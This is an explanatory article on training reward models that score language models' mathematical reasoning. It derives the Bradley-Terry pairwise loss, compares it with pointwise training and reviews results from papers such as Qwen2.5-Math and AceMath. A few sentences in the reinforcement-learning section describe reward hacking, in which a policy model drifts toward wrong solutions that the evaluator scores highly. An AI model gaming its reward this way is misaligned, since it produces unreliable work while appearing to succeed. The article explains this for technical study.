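# Bradley-Terry preference objectives for training reward models of reasoning

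## What does a reward model for reasoning judge, and how is it normally trained?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a number for how good it is. In work on reasoning, the text is a language model's attempt at a problem, most often in mathematics, and the number estimates how likely the attempt is to be right. Some papers call this network a verifier, and "evaluator" covers both terms. An evaluator is usually a language model retrained to output scores.

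Suppose pens come in packs of 12, a pack costs £3, and someone needs 60 pens. A language model might write "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs" on one line and "5 × 3 = 15, so the pens cost £15" on the next. The whole text, including the final answer, is a solution, and each line is a step. Line breaks are usually used to divide solutions into steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) splits solutions at every new line, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits them at blank lines. Because layout determines where a step ends, a step may contain a single multiplication or half an argument.

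An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a full solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step, given the problem and the steps before it. If the second line above read "5 × 3 = 18", a good ORM would give the whole solution a low score, while a good PRM would give the first line a high score and the second a low one.

To rank whole solutions with a PRM, the step scores must be combined into a single number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them and treats the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest score. The choice matters more as solutions get longer. For example, ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60, but their lowest score is still 0.95.

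### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) normally sampled 100 solutions. With their smaller model, accuracy rose until about 400 samples and then fell. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the evaluator scores highly.

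Majority voting is an alternative to best-of-N that picks the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. Lightman and colleagues compared the two methods on new science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 samples per question. Best-of-N got 72.9% right with their PRM and 63.8% with their ORM, while majority voting got 61.3%. The advantage of a PRM over voting depends a good deal on which model writes the solutions. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a new PRM choosing among 64 solutions to competition problems beat majority voting by 67.8% to 63.2% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, but only by 71.4% to 70.6% when the stronger Qwen-2.5-7B did. Zhang and colleagues used eight solutions from a model specialised in mathematics and found that none of their first PRMs beat majority voting on average.

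A PRM can also score an unfinished solution, so it can guide a search. Beam search, for instance, keeps several partial solutions, extends each by a step, and drops the ones with low scores. Uesato and colleagues used a simpler search to produce training examples. They sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this for at most 15 steps. When they chose step by step at test time, however, final-answer errors were 1–2% higher than with best-of-N, which ranks full solutions.

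The third use is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes solutions and a training algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. An ORM gives one reward at the end of a solution, and a PRM gives one after every step. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B both ways. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the ORM and to 84.1% with the PRM. On the harder MATH set, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. The evaluator's mistakes do more harm here than in the other two uses, because training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score, including solutions the evaluator wrongly rewards. This is called reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) saw it begin quickly when they used a PRM trained on ground-truth step labels as the reward.

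Much reinforcement learning now needs no trained evaluator, because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes training on rule-based or verifier-based rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable by program whenever possible, because the check takes almost no compute and is harder to exploit. Trained evaluators are still needed where no such program exists. *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that the reward for a proof has to reflect the full argument, since there is no final answer to check. The trained proof checker in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight independent passes all accept it, and it clearly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh at telling good proofs from bad. Open-ended requests also need a trained evaluator, as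 does best-of-N on any new problem, where nobody has the answer yet. Even with an answer key, a check can leave the training algorithm with nothing to learn from, for example when every sampled solution to a hard problem fails and all get the same reward. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) cites a method called VeriGate that switches on a PRM when outcome rewards give no such signal. However, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned judge of steps brings back the gameability that rule-based checks had removed.

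### Pointwise training

The normal way to train an evaluator is pointwise: each score gets fitted to its own absolute label, such as "this step is correct". For a problem x and the steps s₁ to sₜ, the network first computes a raw number f(x, s₁…sₜ), which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

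rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁…sₜ))

With yₜ as the label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the cross-entropy loss for that step is

loss = −[yₜ · log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) · log(1 − rₜ)]

When the label is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero. If the evaluator scores a correct step at 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If the step is wrong, the same score gives a loss of −log 0.1, about 2.30, so the loss is much larger when the evaluator is confident and wrong than when it is confident and right. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all labelled steps. An ORM uses the same formula, with the full solution in place of the partial one and a single label for the whole solution.

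Squared error, (rₜ − yₜ)², is the common alternative to cross-entropy, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists both as standard. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error by default and reported that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. It mattered more whether the network predicted the solution's label only at the end of the solution or after every token (a word or fragment of a word). Predicting after every token was a noisier task and the network learned it more slowly, but it eventually performed better, while the end-only version soon began to overfit.

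Pointwise training treats each example separately, so it can use a solution even if no other solution to the same problem has been sampled. The score is supposed to estimate the probability that the solution is correct, so 0.9 should mean a 90% chance on both easy and hard problems.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label a full solution is to check its final answer, but the label can be wrong. A solution to the pen problem could claim that 60 ÷ 12 = 6 and that 6 × 3 = 15, and it would get a label of 1 because the two errors lead to the correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correct solution may also be rejected because the model wrote the answer in a format that the program fails to match.

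Checking the final answer doesn't directly show which step was wrong, so the first PRMs relied on human annotators. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then treated every earlier step as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with each step labeled positive, negative or neutral. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they left the steps after the first mistake out of training. The reason Gadetsky and colleagues give for doing this is that once a solution contains an error, it becomes unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct.

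Human labels on this scale are expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced them with estimates made using a language model. The model continues a partial solution several times from the end of the step being labelled, and the share of continuations that reach the known answer is the step's Monte Carlo value. If 6 of 8 continuations from "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs" reach the correct answer of £15, the value is 6/8 = 0.75.

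There are two ways to turn the value into a training label. A soft label is the share itself, here 0.75, and the cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the evaluator outputs exactly 0.75. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Hard labels seem to waste information, since a step with one success in eight gets the same label as a step with eight in eight, but Wang and colleagues used them for convenience. Zhang and colleagues later compared the two and found little difference on raw data. After they removed solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge disagreed about the location of the error, hard labels performed much better. A likely reason is that a soft label reflects both whether the step is right and how hard the rest of the problem is. A correct first step in an olympiad problem may have a value of 0.25 just because the model continuing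 it usually fails later.

The same worry applies to Monte Carlo values in general. They measure how likely one particular model is to reach the correct answer from a partial solution, and that model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. Their PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels reached an average F1 score (which balances catching errors against accepting error-free solutions) of 40.1. Training on the same solutions with labels from a language-model judge gave 46.5, and training on only 264,000 samples with human labels gave 56.5. When the PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the order was reversed, but the three were within about one percentage point of each other.

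Formal tools are a newer source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a proof as correct if its version in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the ordinary-language steps match it. Labels can also have more than two levels. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), experts graded proofs 1 for being complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fundamental flaw.

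### Why anyone would compare instead

Cobbe and colleagues introduced pointwise training to reasoning. They sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained an evaluator on the labelled solutions. With this evaluator, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had only one attempt at each problem. Mathematics problems come with an answer key, so absolute labels were easy to get, and later ORMs and PRMs mostly kept the method.

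Researchers who trained models on human feedback had no answer key, so they used comparisons instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected tens of thousands of comparisons between summaries. They used these to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry objective, a loss that depends only on the difference between the model's scores for the two summaries. This became the standard way to train reward models for chat assistants.

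Researchers combined the two approaches by training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The terminology has been inconsistent since then. Lambert says in *Reward Modeling* that a model trained this way is technically a Bradley-Terry model, not an ORM. It is simpler to use "ORM" to describe what a model scores and to name the training method separately.

One reason to compare single steps is that they can be awkward to label in absolute terms. Lightman and colleagues needed a neutral label for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that step-level supervision is hard even to define in domains where the correctness of an intermediate step is ambiguous. An annotator who cannot say whether a step deserves a 1 may still be able to say that it is better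 than another. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, add that best-of-N only needs a ranking, that labels of 0 and 1 hide which of two acceptable steps is better, and that training on an order should tolerate noisy labels as long as the order is right.

Some arguments for pairwise comparisons apply to automatic labels better than others. He and colleagues get their comparisons by counting successful continuations, so the comparisons don't spare annotators any difficult judgements. Soft labels already distinguish a step with a value of 0.75 from one with 0.25, so pairs aren't needed for that. The argument that comparisons tolerate noise is more promising. If the model that writes the continuations is weak, the values of two rival steps will tend to fall together, so their order may be correct even when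 neither value is accurate. With only eight continuations each, though, chance could easily reverse the order of a step at 5/8 and a step at 4/8.

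## How does the Bradley-Terry objective turn comparisons into scores?

A comparison records which of two items won, but not by how much. Getting from many such records to a score for each item takes an assumption about how scores produce wins. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item a has a score s(a) and

P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b))

Here σ is the same sigmoid as in pointwise training, and s(a) is the network's raw output before any sigmoid. Equal scores give each item a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one score is 0.8 higher, the higher-scoring item's probability is 0.69, and if it is 4 higher, the probability is 0.98.

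The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. They had independently rediscovered a method that Ernst Zermelo devised in the 1920s for rating chess players, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The original version gives each item a positive strength π(a) and sets P(a beats b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)). Writing π(a) as e^(s(a)) gives the formula above.

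In the strength version, the odds of a beating b are π(a)/π(b), so odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a beats c at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule implies the Bradley-Terry model. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, and in practice the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

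Both models share the stronger assumption that one number per item is enough to describe preferences. This fails when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of scores can reproduce them, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Human preferences among reasonable-looking steps could form a cycle, but pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution can't, because the correct one always wins.

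Reward modelling also stretches the model beyond its original use. In a sports league, each team gets its own score, estimated from many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each response appears in a single comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. A network therefore has to compute the score from the text, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to others. In the standard design that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, a small added layer, the scoring head, turns the language model's internal state at the last token into one number. (DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model but computes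 the score from token probabilities instead.)

### From the model to a loss

Suppose there are n preference pairs, and that in pair i the solution wᵢ won and lᵢ lost. The model gives this result the probability σ(s(wᵢ) − s(lᵢ)). If the pairs are independent, the probability of all n results is the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood means choosing the network weights that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and averaging gives a loss to minimise:

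loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(s(wᵢ) − s(lᵢ))

This is the Bradley-Terry objective. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, m. Some papers write the loss for one pair in the equivalent form log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the training as logistic regression on score differences. The loss is the same cross-entropy used in pointwise training, with the margin in place of the raw score and the label always set to 1.

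In the pen problem, suppose the evaluator scores the correct solution at 1.2 and the one containing "5 × 3 = 18" at 0.4. The margin is then 0.8, the probability of the right order is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

The gradient determines what training does with this pair. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so for network weights θ

∇θ loss = −σ(−m) · [∇θ s(w) − ∇θ s(l)]

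A training step therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal force, σ(−m), which is the probability the evaluator assigned to the wrong order.

| Margin | Probability of the right order | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

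A pair that the evaluator ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 counts about 49 times as much as a pair that it ranks correctly by a margin of 4. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are still wrong or close. This is usually desirable, but it causes a problem when labels are noisy. If a pair's labels are swapped, an evaluator that ranks the two solutions correctly will appear badly wrong, and the pair will get a large weight. The weight can't exceed 1, so a single bad label has limited influence on any one step.

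### Why only the difference between scores counts

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 6.2 and 5.4. The margin is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the weight in the gradient stay the same.

In pointwise training, by contrast, the shift raises the loss sharply. With the original scores, the cross-entropy loss is 0.26 for the correct solution and 0.91 for the incorrect one, about 1.18 in total. After the shift, the total is about 5.4, nearly all of it from the incorrect solution, which the evaluator now rates as 99.5% likely to be correct.

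Zhao proves that adding any amount c(x) to the scores of all solutions to problem x leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, and c(x) can differ between problems. The training data therefore determine the scores only up to one unknown constant per problem.

Sports statisticians resolve the same ambiguity by convention, for example by making all the scores sum to zero. One convention is enough for a whole league because a chain of matches links any two teams. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking is impossible without such links. Preference pairs for reasoning normally compare two solutions to the same problem, so no chain of comparisons links different problems, and each problem's set of scores can shift by its own constant. A trained network still outputs scores at some level for each problem, but the loss does not depend on that level, which matters when someone wants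 to compare scores across problems or set a pass mark.

### What pairs of correct and incorrect solutions teach

Most preference pairs in reasoning come from an answer key rather than from anyone's preferences, so we can work out exactly which scores the objective leads to.

Let η(y) be the chance that solution y is correct, given what the evaluator can tell from its text. Each solution is either right or wrong, so η(y) can be read as the share of correct solutions among those that look the same as y to the evaluator. Let p be the problem's base rate, the share of all sampled solutions that are correct, and let g(y) be the probability that the language model writes y. The log-odds of a probability q are logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), and the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability.

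Each pair joins a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. By Bayes' rule, the correct one is y with probability g(y)η(y)/p, and the incorrect one is y′ with probability g(y′)(1 − η(y′))/(1 − p). So if a pair consists of y and y′, the odds that y is the correct one are

η(y)(1 − η(y′)) / [η(y′)(1 − η(y))]

Both g and p have cancelled. The logarithm of these odds is logit η(y) − logit η(y′), while the Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds to s(y) − s(y′). The loss is lowest when the two agree for every pair, which means that

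s(y) = logit η(y) + constant

Menon and Williamson (2016) prove this result in *Bipartite Ranking* and show that no other scores are optimal. Hamilton and colleagues derive the same formula from a sudden-death shoot-out, in which two teams keep taking shots until one scores and the other misses. A team's Bradley-Terry score is then the log-odds that any one of its shots succeeds.

Because the constant is free, the optimum can equally be written as

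s(y) = logit η(y) − logit p + constant

The first two terms together are the logarithm of how many times more common y is among correct solutions than among incorrect ones. This is the evidence that the text itself provides, with the difficulty of the problem removed. Pointwise cross-entropy is lowest when σ(f) equals η(y), so the optimal f is logit η(y), which is this evidence plus logit p. Unlike pairwise training, pointwise training therefore requires the model to learn how hard each problem is.

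For example, suppose a language model tries methods A and B equally often on a problem. Solutions using A are right 80% of the time and those using B 40% of the time, so the base rate is 0.6. Assume the evaluator can recognise only the method. Pointwise training gives scores of logit 0.8 = 1.39 for A and logit 0.4 = −0.41 for B. Pairwise training can give any two scores with the same gap of 1.79, such as 0.98 and −0.81, which are the pointwise scores minus logit 0.6.

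Counting the pairs confirms the gap. Half of all pairs join a correct A with an incorrect B, and one in twelve joins a correct B with an incorrect A. A therefore wins 6/7 of the pairs in which the methods differ, which matches σ(1.79). In the remaining five in twelve pairs, both solutions use the same method, so those pairs give no information about which method is better.

### Why the two methods can still differ in practice

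With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, both kinds of training rank the solutions to a problem in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same one. The agreement doesn't depend on reaching the exact optimum. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* and *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) both concern this question. The latter bounds an evaluator's excess ranking errors by how far its pointwise loss is above its minimum, so an evaluator that gets close to the minimum on absolute labels must also rank well.

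Any advantage of pairwise training must come from ways real training falls short of this ideal. For example, networks have limited capacity and see limited data. Suppose half the problems in a dataset have a base rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. An evaluator that only learns to tell easy problems from hard ones, and gives every solution to a problem the same score, can cut its average pointwise loss from 0.69 to 0.33 but is still useless for best-of-N. Its Bradley-Terry loss stays at 0.69, the same as guessing, because every margin is zero. Since learning difficulty doesn't lower the pairwise loss, whatever the network learns to lower it must help separate good solutions from bad ones. However, estimating whether a solution is likely to be right also requires knowing the problem's difficulty.

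Pairwise and pointwise training also weight problems differently. Suppose a language model generates 100 solutions to each of three problems, and 50, 90 and 100 of them are correct, respectively. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one gives 2,500 pairs for the first problem, 900 for the second and none for the third. Pointwise training uses 100 examples from each. Without some correction, problems of middling difficulty dominate pairwise training, and problems that the language model always or never solves contribute nothing.

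The pairs from one problem also overlap, since each solution appears in many of them. Lambert describes how OpenAI handled this for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Shuffling these into the dataset as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with more responses didn't get more weight.

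Label noise is a less obvious source of differences between Bradley-Terry and pointwise training. Suppose an answer checker flips 10% of labels at random. A solution with an 80% chance of being correct then gets a positive label 74% of the time, and one with a 40% chance gets it 42% of the time. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same under both methods. If the errors favour a particular kind of solution, such as bad reasoning that often reaches the right answer, they can reverse the order under both methods. So when the pairs come from the same labels that pointwise training would use, the objective alone doesn't justify the claim that comparisons tolerate noise. The comparisons would have to be more reliable than the absolute labels, or have a benefit that appears only with limited data.

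### Why scores can grow without limit

In the example with two methods, the best margin was finite because A beat B in most comparisons but not all. If an evaluator can tell every correct solution from every incorrect one, η(y) is always 1 or 0, and its log-odds are infinite.

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once an evaluator ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by 10 reduces the loss further. In the pen example, this would raise the margin from 0.8 to 8 and cut the loss from 0.37 to 0.0003, although the evaluator would have learned nothing new.

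In 1957, Lester Ford proved that the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. Pairs built from an answer key always break this condition, because no incorrect solution ever beats a correct one. If each solution had a freely adjustable score, fitting would push the scores of correct and incorrect solutions apart without limit.

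The drift would be slow, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. For large margins the weight σ(−m) is about e⁻ᵐ, so moving from a margin of 5 to one of 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. A real network also uses the same weights to score every solution, and some correct and incorrect solutions look alike, which limits how far apart their scores can grow. Developers can limit the growth further by stopping training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. Adding a ridge penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the squared scores, guarantees that the optimal scores are finite.

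When the labels are perfectly separable, the raw scores from pointwise cross-entropy also grow without bound, but a sigmoid keeps the final output between 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry evaluator normally outputs the raw score, so the size of a margin may partly reflect how long training lasted. A margin of 8 in one evaluator therefore does not necessarily mean more than a margin of 3 in another.

### Soft labels, ties and required margins

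The basic objective treats every comparison as certain. A soft preference label q instead gives the probability that the first solution is better, and the loss becomes

loss = −q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m)

where m is now the first solution's score minus the second's. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = q, so the margin has a finite target, logit q. If three out of four annotators prefer the first solution, q is 0.75 and the target is 1.10. Pushing the scores further apart than this increases the loss.

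Monte Carlo values can supply soft labels too. Suppose continuations from one step succeed 6 times out of 8 and continuations from a rival step succeed 2 times out of 8. By the shoot-out formula, if exactly one of two new continuations succeeds, the chance that it comes from the first step is 0.9. For steps at 5/8 and 4/8, the chance is 0.625. With hard labels, both comparisons would count as equally certain. Soft labels computed this way are still overconfident at the extremes. A step at 8/8 gets a label of 1 against any rival below 8/8, even though eight successes don't prove that failure is impossible.

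Ties need separate treatment, because the standard model has no room for them. The simplest option is to leave them out, which is what happens when every pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution. Another is to set q to 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. A third is to give ties a probability of their own. *EmoPrefer* (2025), which ranks AI models by their wins, losses and ties, adds a constant β to the strength formula:

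P(a wins) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b) + β)

P(tie) = β / (π(a) + π(b) + β)

With the strengths from the pen example, 3.32 and 1.49, and β = 1, the correct solution wins with probability 0.57, loses with 0.26 and ties with 0.17. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies the strengths by about 148 but leaves β alone, so the chance of a tie falls almost to zero. Shifting both scores equally therefore changes the predictions, but only because the formula assumes that strong items tie less often than weak ones. This seems wrong for reasoning, since two correct solutions are as much a tie as two incorrect ones. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension avoids the assumption by making the tie term proportional to √(π(a)π(b)), which grows with the strengths.

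Sometimes annotators also record how much better the winner was. One way to use this information is to require a larger margin for clearer wins:

loss = −log σ(m − d)

Here d is the required margin. Meta used this method for its Llama 2 models, and Lambert illustrates it with two responses rated 5 and 2, so that d is 3. In the pen example, a margin of 3 would raise the loss from 0.37 to 2.31 and the weight in the gradient from 0.31 to 0.90. The pair would still have a strong effect on training long after the network had learned to rank the two responses correctly. But d sets no upper limit, so it doesn't stop scores from growing. The method also didn't become standard, and Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as it scaled up.

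### Ranking more than two solutions

When there is a ranking of several solutions, one option is to split it into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model handles the whole list at once by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The first choice is among all the solutions, the next among those that remain, and so on, and at each stage a solution's chance is its share of the remaining strength. For three solutions with strengths π₁, π₂ and π₃,

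P(1 first, 2 second, 3 third) = π₁/(π₁ + π₂ + π₃) × π₂/(π₂ + π₃)

Suppose the scores are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The first factor is 0.61 and the second is 0.71, so the ranking has a probability of 0.44. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.83. Splitting the ranking into three pairs and adding up their Bradley-Terry losses gives 0.88. With only two solutions, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. For any number of solutions, adding the same constant to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged, as it does in Bradley-Terry. Lambert notes that the Starling chat models used a reward model trained with the Plackett-Luce loss.

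An answer key doesn't produce a full ranking because it doesn't order the incorrect solutions. If a list contains one correct solution and several incorrect ones, only the first factor applies, which is the correct solution's share of the total strength.

Plackett-Luce also assumes that the relative odds of choosing between two items don't depend on what else is in the list. Fang and colleagues mention a well-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. The model predicts that painting half the buses a different colour will make people more likely to travel by bus, when it shouldn't. Language models often produce near-copies of the same solution, so the objection applies to reasoning too. In the pen example, the correct solution has a 0.69 chance of coming first against one incorrect rival. Against nine copies of that rival, its chance falls to 0.20 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 1.62,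 although the evaluator has made no new mistake. Removing duplicates before training avoids this.

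## How are pairs of full solutions built, and what do models trained on them learn?

The standard recipe needs only problems with known answers and a language model to attempt them. Developers sample several solutions to each problem, check the final answers, and pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then use these pairs to train a fine-tuned language model with a scoring head, using the Bradley-Terry objective. The result is an explicit reward model. (V-STaR and Math-Rev, two evaluators with no scoring head, learn from the same kind of pairs.)

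Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, applied this recipe to 361,000 problems in English and 257,000 in Chinese, with six solutions to each. If k of the six are correct, there are k(6 − k) possible pairs, and the loss for the problem is the average over all of them:

loss = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] · Σ log σ(s(correct) − s(incorrect))

They call this a listwise loss, and the network does process all six solutions together, but unlike Plackett-Luce, the loss contains only pairwise terms. With three correct and three incorrect solutions, there are nine pairs, so training on each pair separately would send 18 solutions through the network. The listwise version scores each of the six once. Dividing by k(6 − k), the number of pairs, gives every problem the same weight, so problems of medium difficulty no longer dominate.

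Problems whose six solutions are all correct or all incorrect still drop out, which removes many of the easiest and hardest problems. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all six solutions right 53% of the time, and one that solves it 10% of the time will get all six wrong just as often. At a success rate of 50%, only 3% of problems drop out. To keep a better balance of difficulty, Yang and colleagues added solutions from earlier versions of their model and from models of other sizes.

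The finished 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among eight solutions from each of three Qwen2.5-Math models. The figures are average accuracies on seven English-language benchmarks.

| Model writing the solutions | One attempt | Majority vote of 8 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| 72B | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

The reward model's advantage over voting shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.6 as the model writing the solutions gets stronger. The 0.6 is a little misleading because one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science questions, lowers the average. Voting beat the reward model on that benchmark by 84.9% to 80.1%, but the reward model was ahead by an average of 1.5 points on the other six.

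### Which solutions to compare

*AceMath* (2024) describes a similar reward model trained on a wider range of solutions. For each problem, its developers took four solutions from each of 14 language models and kept six of the 56 for training.

If correct solutions mostly come from one source and incorrect ones from another, an evaluator can rank the pairs by recognising the source. Using many source models helps prevent this. Two benchmarks based on the same 500 problems show how much it can matter. RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by GPT-4, while RewardMath compares a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 with nine incorrect ones written by models. Internlm2-7b-reward, a general-purpose reward model, scored 94.9% on RewardBench and 37.3% on RewardMath. The larger number of comparisons explains only part of the drop, since a model that wins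 94.9% of single comparisons should win nine in a row about 62% of the time, even if its errors are independent. The larger AceMath reward model scored 97.1% on RewardBench and 68.9% on RewardMath.

Some solutions labeled incorrect are actually correct, because formatting differences can mislead the answer checker and AceMath's reference answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, may be wrong. To avoid training on such mistakes, AceMath scored every solution with the Qwen2.5-Math reward model and sampled only from the 14 highest-scoring solutions labeled correct and the 14 lowest-scoring ones labeled incorrect. This raised the best-of-8 accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter reward model from 67.07% to 67.41%. However, the filter also discards the most convincing wrong solutions, which a reward model most needs to learn to reject.

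Subtly wrong answers are hard to produce on purpose. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, found that asking strong language models for them didn't work. Instead, they had a model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic, and used a strong model's response to the altered prompt as the worse item. The better item was a weaker model's response to the original prompt. An evaluator trained on these pairs can't succeed by preferring the stronger model's style.

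Pairs can also be built by editing one quality of a response at a time. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, did this with tutors' replies to students' mistakes, for example by making a reply clearer while changing little else. Their 0.5-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model matched human preferences on 69% of pairs when trained on edited replies alone, and on 74% when they added pairs ranked from existing annotations.

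### What AceMath's tests show about the loss

The AceMath team tested reward models on solutions from eight language models. For each problem, they drew 8 of 64 solutions, had the reward model choose one, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random seeds. The 72-billion-parameter AceMath model reached 69.53%, compared with 68.46% for the Qwen2.5-Math reward model and 64.95% for majority voting. A perfect evaluator would have reached 77.21%, so the AceMath model achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over voting. Four general-purpose reward models did worse than voting, scoring between 61.3% and 62.8%.

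*AceMath* also compares losses on the same solutions, which few papers do. At 7 billion parameters, the listwise Bradley-Terry loss reached 67.41% accuracy. Handling each pair separately gave 67.33% and took 3.7 times as long to train. The listwise form therefore saved computation without clearly improving accuracy, although Yang and colleagues credit it with both. The two pointwise losses, cross-entropy and squared error, reached 66.93% and 66.79%. At 72 billion parameters, cross-entropy reached 68.66% and Bradley-Terry 69.53%.

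The differences go in the same direction at both sizes but are under one point. Starting from a different fine-tuned model lowered the 7-billion-parameter evaluator's score by 0.48 points, about as much as switching to cross-entropy did. Averaging over 100 seeds removes most of the random variation from sampling solutions, but not the variation between training runs.

### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

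When each pair joins a random correct solution with a random incorrect one, the ideal Bradley-Terry score is the log-odds that a solution is correct, plus a constant. Other ways of choosing pairs lead to other scores. If the winner and loser are drawn independently, the ideal score is

s(y) = log[W(y) / L(y)] + constant

where W(y) is the probability of drawing y as the winner and L(y) the probability of drawing it as the loser. This has an odd consequence for AceMath's filter. A correct solution that the Qwen2.5-Math reward model rates poorly will seldom appear as a winner, and an incorrect one that it rates highly will seldom appear as a loser. The new evaluator therefore partly learns the old one's preferences, including its mistakes.

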